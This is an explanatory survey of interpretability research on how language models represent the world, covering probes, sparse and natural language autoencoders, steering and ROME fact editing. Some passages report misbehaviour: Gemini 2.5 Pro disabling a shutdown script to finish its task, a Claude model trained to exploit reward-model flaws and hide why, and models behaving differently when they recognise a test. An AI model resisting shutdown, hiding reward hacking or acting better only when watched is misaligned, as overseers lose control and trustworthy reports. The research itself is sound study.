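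*Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) has since expanded the idea of a dashboard by adding the system's models of the world to those of the user and itself. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (September 2026) extended the experiments to 13 user attributes in three small open models, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo-3. It compresses what a network encodes about the user into a single vector, from which probes recover the attributes almost as well as from the full activations. Its steering experiments include random vectors for comparison, which helps to separate the effect of changing an attribute from that of disturbing the network. Even a successful comparison would not show how much of a chatbot's everyday bias comes from the user model, because added vectors may push the activations further than ordinary conversations do.

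## Why is the internal model hard to observe?

Anyone who has a network's weights can record every number it computes. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2 has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its residual stream has 131,072 values for each token, or about 131 million for a text of a thousand tokens. The record is complete and exact, but the numbers are unlabelled, and nobody can tell by looking at them which, if any, represent where a user lives or who owns the top in the story about Jack.

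### More concepts than dimensions

Nothing in the design of a transformer requires each number to have a meaning of its own, as the value of the sentiment neuron seemed to. One could apply the same rotation to every vector in the residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a network that produces the same text from different numbers. Researchers therefore usually look for directions, which are fixed combinations of many numbers.

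Networks also seem to represent far more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, a network whose vectors have only two numbers could represent three topics by spacing them evenly around a circle.

| Topic | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Paris | −0.50 | −0.87 |

To check for a topic, we multiply the vector by the topic's direction, number by number, and add up the results. A text about chess and rain produces the sum of their directions, (0.50, 0.87). The check gives about 0.5 for chess, 0.5 for rain and −1 for Paris, so the positive results correctly identify the two topics. But the vector's first number can't be interpreted by itself, because all three topics affect it. If a text is about all three, their directions cancel to (0, 0), the same vector as for a text about none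 of them. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once.

Real networks have many more dimensions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, where 0 means a right angle, so thousands of directions can coexist with little interference. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial activations for testing reading tools, packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a language model with 2 billion weights would be about as crowded if it represented a billion features.

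### Probes

Researchers can train a probe to detect a property without knowing how the model encodes it, because they use inputs for which they already know the property's value.

A perfect fit to the training examples can be empty. Take 4,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each and label every vector by tossing a coin. A linear probe has 4,096 weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and it fits the labels if it satisfies 4,000 equations:

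$$w\cdot x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,4000$$

Here $x_i$ is a vector and $y_i$ is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. There are more unknowns than equations, so if the vectors are in general position (no special alignments, such as three points on a line), a solution exists for every possible sequence of tosses. The probe therefore scores 100% on labels that have nothing to do with the network. Even with 8,194 vectors, a linear probe can separate heads from tails perfectly for half of all possible sequences.

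Researchers can detect this failure by training the probe on some of the examples and scoring it only on the rest, the held-out data. A probe fitted to coin tosses would be right about half the time on the held-out examples.

Held-out examples will not reveal that a probe relies on an irrelevant cue if they share that cue with the training examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on probes for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights. Their harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which also differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in brackets. A probe could have detected the brackets instead of the harm, and held-out requests from the same collections would not have revealed this. The team removed these differences and tested the probes on other collections, with jailbreaks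 (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training) absent from the training data. It also included harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as repeating a harmful request in capitals.

Linear probes were nearly perfect even on these 3,850 new examples. This matters more than their fit to the 4,046 training examples, because Gemma's vectors have 3,584 numbers, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labels to that many examples.

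A probe can also do well on held-out data by memorising words. When a probe is trained to predict parts of speech, most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, so the probe can learn that "river" is a noun. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they give every word a random label, the same wherever it occurs, and train an identical probe to predict these labels. The network cannot have learned the labels, so any success above chance comes from the probe memorising them. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, while a simpler one scores 95% and 70%. The simpler probe is better evidence about the network, because less of its accuracy can come from memorising words. Comparisons with untrained networks and static word vectors serve a similar purpose.

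None of these checks shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Probes recovered boards from the chess networks and grids from the prompt experiments even when the models' answers did not follow them. A probe can also detect only what researchers thought to look for, as the failed search for disc colours in Othello-GPT showed. Researchers can at least list the squares of a board game, but nobody has such a list for the world that ordinary text describes.

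### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder collects candidate directions without a list of properties or any labels. It is a small network that converts an activation $h$ into many feature values $f_j$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(Wh + c), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each $d_j$ is a direction in a large dictionary, which the autoencoder learns together with $W$, $c$ and $b$. In a common version, training minimises

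$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first part measures the reconstruction error, and the second discourages using many features at once. The second part suits superposition, which also depends on few concepts being present at a time. A person or a language model then names each feature after reading the passages in which it is most active.

Researchers have used this method to discover, for example, that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, which is relevant to why models sometimes guess. Smith and colleagues used features to notice the telltale brackets in their data.

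Smith and colleagues found that the method was worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests. A probe that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar held-out requests, but it did clearly worse than a linear probe on the new collections and jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction $\hat h$ also did worse than one trained on $h$, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

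Smith and colleagues left open whether the features were wrong. Gemma may have no single representation of harmful intent, in which case the probe had combined many smaller ones. Other comparisons were also disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting spurious cues. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how the autoencoders' apparent advantages kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare with.

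It is also unclear whether the features are the units the network itself uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used a second autoencoder to break features down further. A feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The objects researchers find in a world model may therefore depend on the dictionary size they chose.

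Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance in the data. A good reconstruction therefore did not show that an autoencoder had found the true features.

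### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

After comparing sparse autoencoders with probes, the DeepMind team cut back its basic research on the autoencoders. By the end of 2025, it had also turned away from the larger aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. It now recommends "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first.

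One of its cases involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took precedence. When the prompt stated that shutdown took precedence, the model always allowed it, so the team did not need to examine the model's activations.

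Critics objected that researchers rarely make major discoveries by picking problems for their expected payoff. Solving problems chosen this way may also bring researchers no closer to a full description of a network's world model. For example, a probe that reliably detects harmful requests is useful even if nobody learns what else the network represents.

In a position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results for sparse autoencoders come mostly from tasks with a known concept, for which researchers can collect labelled examples and train a probe. They think sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for, and the DeepMind team reached much the same view. For a world model, this suggests using features to find properties the network might represent, then using probes to test for each one.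 This approach would still miss any features the dictionary leaves out, and the results on artificial data suggest that this could be most of them.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that describes activations in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool is built from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation comes from, and tries to reproduce the activation from this description alone.

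They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $z$ is the description, $\text{AR}(z)$ is the vector the reconstructor produces from it, and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, as with $R^2$.

An unprepared verbaliser writes nonsense, because the original model never received such vectors as tokens. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess, for many pieces of text, what a language model would be thinking about at the end, and trained both copies on these guesses. After this training, the score was about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training stage, the verbaliser was rewarded more when its descriptions let the reconstructor match the activation more closely, and the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. The final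 scores were between 0.6 and 0.8. This stage did not directly reward true or even readable text, although a penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point.

The descriptions helped to explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In one, they mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. The model seemed to represent the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English, and this mistaken representation led it to answer in the wrong language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

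The descriptions can also indicate how a model represents its own situation. Anthropic tests its models in staged scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the descriptions contained signs that Claude recognised a test, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations. These figures are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model "believed" it was in one, because 50 tokens were sampled from each response and a case counted if any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness.

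A harder test was an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. It was then trained to act on 47 of them and to hide its reason for doing so. An auditor, also a language model, had to discover what caused all the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Those without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading activations.

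The auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained traces of the fictional study. It may have added this knowledge to its descriptions instead of reading it from the activations. Controlled experiments have found that this often happens with other verbalisation methods. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular activation represents, but it hardly matters for an audit, since either way the knowledge came from the model under investigation.

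The computation required limits how much one can read in this way. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, the method's main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The method then generates about 500 tokens of description per activation, so reading every position in a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer yields about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full.

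### Editing the description

If a description captures something that the model uses, changing it should change the model's behaviour. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model was going to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and they added the difference $\Delta$ between these vectors to the model's activation at that point:

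$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When it was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Haiku 3.5 consistently changed its rhyme when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

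Since the new description contained the word "mouse", the vector may simply have made that word more likely. Another test avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the corresponding vector at a single token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, even though the edit introduced no number. The description therefore seems to have captured how the model represented the reward. The effect is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's choice and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

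### Invented details

Many statements in the descriptions are false. When one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description called him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of statements about its theme, but only 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and put more trust in statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. They could check only statements about the text, so nobody knows whether the same rules of thumb apply to statements about what the model is thinking.

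Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. More than 75% of the statements each autoencoder produced were unsupported by the text or contradicted it. The descriptions still contained enough correct information that another language model, given only a description and ten possible continuations of the text, picked the right one at least 96.6% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, but Lek and colleagues retrained the tool on three open models and found that false statements became more common as the reconstructions improved.

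Another experiment showed that the score depends little on whether the descriptions are true. Researchers trained two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses about each text, and the other from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. They then had a language model judge how many statements in the descriptions were true of the text.

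| | Started from ordinary guesses | Started from false statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reached nearly the same score even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. One reason may be that Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to invent everything else. An autoencoder trained on only the part of each description about the last token scored 0.67, so the other parts may add little to the reconstruction. The false statements may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor learned to decode. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's usual training texts, and its ordinary autoencoder's descriptions were much less accurate than those from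 the Opus 4.6 autoencoder.

Training can reward accurate descriptions directly. In an experiment on a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, adding a reward for names and numbers that occur in the text raised their share from 12% to 42%, while the reconstruction score stayed about the same. But this reward checks a description against the text, not against the network. If the network had represented a name incorrectly, the reward would favour a description with the correct name, which would hide the kind of mistake that someone looking for a faulty world model wants to find.

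### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that these failures follow from the training goal. A description can identify one activation among many and still be wrong about what that activation does. They compare this to a person's sincere but mistaken account of why they acted.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will understand the description correctly. If the verbaliser swaps the words "doctor" and "lawyer", and the reconstructor reverses the swap before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction is as good as before, but a person who reads the description learns something false. The same holds for any consistent change in what the words mean, which leaves the score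 unchanged just as rotating a network's vectors can leave its output unchanged.

The proof does not show that such private codes occur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which lowered the score only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in the autoencoder for Gemma 3, but not in the one for Qwen2.5.

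Denamganaï then measured how much a reader learns. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote one true account and several false ones that differed from it in only one or two statements. Another language model read the autoencoder's description and ranked the accounts. If its score was $s$, and it scored $s_0$ after the descriptions had been shuffled between conversations, its gain was

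$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

A gain of 0% means the description did not help, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The shuffled score plays the same role as a control task for a probe. The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5 and about 25% for Gemma 3 with the autoencoder's description, compared with 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. Readers were much better at telling which conversation a description belonged to, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen2.5. The descriptions therefore contained enough information to recognise the conversation, but not enough to get its details right.

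One could check such accounts against the conversation without the activations, so Denamganaï also tested something that the conversation does not reveal. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then again without it, which showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little from them about the hint's effect. The probe succeeded here because Denamganaï knew what to look for.

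These tools can still read simple content that the text does not supply. *NLAs read thoughts beyond the J-space* added vectors for 24 concepts to activations from unrelated text, and the descriptions named all 24. When a concept made up only a small part of the activation, the description named it 46% of the time, and never when the concept was absent. Random vectors produced no such reports. The descriptions are therefore unlikely to be mere guesses based on the text, but naming a single concept is much easier than reporting correctly who did what to whom.

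Lek and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that the reconstructor must produce a single vector. Suppose an activation could point right, left, up or down with equal probability, and the description correctly says it is horizontal. This rules out two directions, but the average of left and right is zero, as is the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best guess is still zero and the verbaliser gets no reward for the information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from "right" or "up", the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to tell that it came from "right". In tests on three models, false statements increased less than under the original method and the descriptions kept much of their usefulness, but the new reward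 still doesn't measure whether the statements are true.

### Words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic published a cheaper method that reads an activation as a list of words. For each token in the vocabulary, the Jacobian lens finds the direction that makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later on. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, the researchers calculate how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affects the final layer at that position and all later ones. They average this over a thousand texts:

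$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's usual last step then converts the result into a score for each token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate what the activation generally prepares the model to output from how the model uses it in one sentence.

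When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that replacing the "France" pattern with "China" for questions about the capital, language, continent and currency changed all four answers to fit China. For these questions, the model seems to use one shared representation of the country instead of separate fragments, the kind of coherence the taxi networks lacked.

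However, the lens can read only a small part of the model, which Anthropic puts at under 10% of the network's activity, with room for only some dozens of concepts at once. When the researchers removed that part's most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers. There are more word directions than dimensions, so an activation has no unique breakdown into words. A list of words also leaves out how they are related, so "Jack", "Janet" and "top" could describe a story in which either Jack or Janet owns the top.

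The lens can also give a misleading picture of what the model will do. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part of the activations that the lens reads. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

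## Why is the internal model hard to change in a controlled way?

The swap of "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's activations changed some of the computations that depend on the language but not others. A clean intervention needs a known variable, a way to set only that variable, and a prediction of what should follow. The edits to Othello-GPT's board came close to this standard, because the variable was the content of one square and the rules of the game determined which moves should become legal.

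Facts about the real world rarely come with such rules. If the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, visitors would fly to Italy to see it, but it is unclear whether Paris would have another famous tower or whether Gustave Eiffel would have worked in Italy.

### Patching and steering

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run of a network with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, illustrates the procedure with two landmarks:

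1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It predicts "Rome".
3. Repeat the run on the Colosseum, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the run on the Eiffel Tower.

If the prediction shifts towards "Paris", the inserted activation contained enough information to change the answer. Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

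Replacing a whole activation changes too much for a clean intervention. The vector may also encode that the landmark is a tower, that it is made of iron and that it dates from the nineteenth century. A finer version replaces only the part of the vector that lies along one direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Here $h_A$ is the activation from the Eiffel Tower run and $h_B$ is the activation from the Colosseum run. Patching along $v$ leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. To find $v$, researchers often use distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it changes the output in the desired way.

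Steering adds a vector $\alpha v$ to the activations while the network generates text, and needs no second run at that time. Researchers choose $v$ in advance, for example by subtracting the average activation on texts about Paris from the average on texts about Rome, and use $\alpha$ to set the strength. This makes Rome a more likely topic in general, rather than changing only where the model places the Eiffel Tower. When Anthropic amplified features for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, the model brought up the bridge whatever the subject. Steering clearly affects the output, but it does not set a variable in the internal model to a definite value.

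It is also unclear which way of finding steering vectors works best. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. According to a later paper, however, sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Patching and steering don't change the weights, so their effects end with the run. Knowledge editing changes a few weights to change one fact permanently. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, rank-one model editing (ROME), along with a way to find where a network stores a fact.

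"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. In the first run, the model processes a prompt normally, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. The second run adds random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, which makes the right answer less probable. The third run keeps the noise but restores a single activation to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of these points.

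At that token, feed-forward blocks contributed far more than attention blocks. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers work like a memory. Each block turns the name into a vector called a key, $k$, and multiplies it by a weight matrix, $W$, to get a second vector, the value, which encodes what the network has learned about the subject.

ROME changes what the memory returns for one key. To move the Eiffel Tower, it first runs the network on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the keys, which gives $k_*$. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the network predict "Rome" when asked where the tower is. The search also penalises changes to how the network continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, it changes the matrix to

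$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. The matrix $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text and is meant to keep the change from disturbing them.

A memory with two numbers per key shows what the edit does. Suppose the value's first number stands for Paris and its second for Rome, and that $W$ at first returns each key unchanged. For simplicity, leave out $C$. Setting the Eiffel Tower's value to (0, 1) then has these effects:

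| Landmark | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Paris | (0, 1), Rome |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | (0, 1), Rome | (0, 1), Rome |
| Louvre | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6), Paris | (0, 1.4), Rome |

The Colosseum's key is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit does not affect it. The Louvre's key is similar to the tower's, so the edit also changes the Louvre's stored location to Rome. An edit therefore affects facts with similar keys, which may not be the facts that logically depend on the edited one.

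ROME did well on Meng and colleagues' own tests. They edited thousands of false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After almost every edit, the network gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement reduced that figure to 40.4%. On the project's web page, Meng and colleagues demonstrate the Eiffel Tower edit with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. That edit also changed the answers to less direct questions. When asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the edited model gave directions to Rome, and when asked about nearby sights, it suggested places in Rome.

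### The tower that is still in Paris

The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* tested the edit on other prompts, mostly with GPT-2. When a prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower", the edited model placed the tower in Rome. When prompted for the name of the famous tower in Rome, it gave the Colosseum, and for the same prompt about Paris it still gave the Eiffel Tower. One continuation of the Paris prompt named the Eiffel Tower and then added that it was in Rome.

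Edits also often failed to carry over when a prompt described the subject instead of naming it. After an edit that made French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos, the model's answers followed the edit for every prompt with his name, and in one continuation he was born in Paris. But when the prompt said "the founder of Amazon", the edited model answered Spanish. Editing where "cheese" comes from had no effect on "fromage", the French word for it, but did change the probabilities for cheddar, feta and gouda. These were a few hand-picked prompts, and according to the post, the results depended on their wording. But they fit the mechanism, because a question about the famous tower in Paris doesn't contain the tower's name, so we wouldn't expect the network to produce the key that the edit changed. Meng and colleagues also say that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so the reverse statement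 needs a separate edit.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) developed a systematic test of this problem in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They use the term "ripple effects" for the other facts that should change when one fact is edited. Their benchmark uses six kinds of question. One of its edits gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

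| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is also a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is also a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
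| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

They tested ROME and two other methods, MEMIT and MEND, on models with up to 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that had worked on the edited fact, and only questions about surrounding facts that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but accuracy on logical consequences was lower, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

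Edits also damaged facts they should have left unchanged. After an edit, GPT-2 correctly answered only 34% to 39% of questions about other properties of the same subject. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights. The model had kept its old answer in only about a fifth of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

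These failures may have occurred because the edit missed a connection that the network does have, or because the network stored the consequences as separate facts with no connection to miss. The same study offers a partial answer, from a test that put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing any weights. With LLaMA and popular subjects, accuracy on logical consequences rose from 22.0% under ROME to 57.2% with the prompt, and accuracy on the subject's other properties rose from 20.6% to 78.0%. LLaMA could therefore use the fact in the prompt to work out many of the consequences that it got wrong after its weights were edited.

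### Editing methods since 2023

MEMIT, a later method by Meng and colleagues, spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts, whereas ROME damages a model after about ten edits, according to the LessWrong post. Sometimes a single ROME edit made a model collapse, a problem that *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) aims to solve.

Ripple effects remain a problem. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (June 2026) ran Cohen and colleagues' tests on 100 edits about popular subjects. It mainly studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, but it also edited two ordinary models, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. The ordinary models correctly answered questions about the subject's other properties 41% to 65% of the time, and the masked models did so 51% to 73% of the time. The models always kept the other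 members of a list, such as existing siblings.

These figures look better than those of 2023, but each covers only the edits that worked in that setting, which ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100. This makes them a poor basis for ranking methods or measuring progress. Other work from 2026 still treats ripple effects as unsolved. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict them from how entangled a network's representations are, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) presents an editing method that takes a fact's neighbours into account.

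### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Averaged over many facts, edits worked best in roughly the layers that tracing had picked out, and they took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether tracing also picks out the best layers to edit for individual facts.

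They took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. For each one, they measured how much of the right answer's probability each layer restored, then edited the fact with ROME at that layer. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, layers with a large tracing effect should have high scores. The correlation between tracing effect and score was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

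There was little variation to explain, since the average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. When an edit works at nearly every layer, its success at one layer is weak evidence that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Tracing now predicted success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

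An edit can change the model's answer without replacing the stored fact, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A strong enough signal for "Rome" from one layer can outweigh a signal for "Paris" from another. The old fact may then still be in the weights, and the model could use it to answer any question that does not trigger the new signal.

### Backups

Removing part of a network and measuring the change in its output doesn't reveal what that part does if later parts make up for the loss. Suppose a network's score for "Paris" is 5.0, of which one attention block contributes 2.0. If researchers remove that block and a previously inactive later block supplies 1.6, the score falls by only 0.4.

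| What researchers do | Block | Backup | Everything else | Score | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | |
| Remove the block | 0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Remove the backup | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The block's measured effect is 0.4, a fifth of its contribution, and the backup appears to do nothing. The full effect of 2.0 appears only when both are removed.

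*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found such self-repair in language models and describes it with a simple formula. The output is $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $u$ is the input and $x$ is a part that normally copies it. The function $f$ represents the later layers and is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. With an input of 2, the output is 2. If researchers set $x$ to 0, $f$ becomes 2 and the output stays the same, even though $x$ normally supplies all of it. Removing $x$ would also have no effect if later layers always erased it, with $f = -x$, but the output would then be 0 with or without $x$. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a null result alone whether a part normally has no effect on the output or is replaced when they remove it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continues this research.

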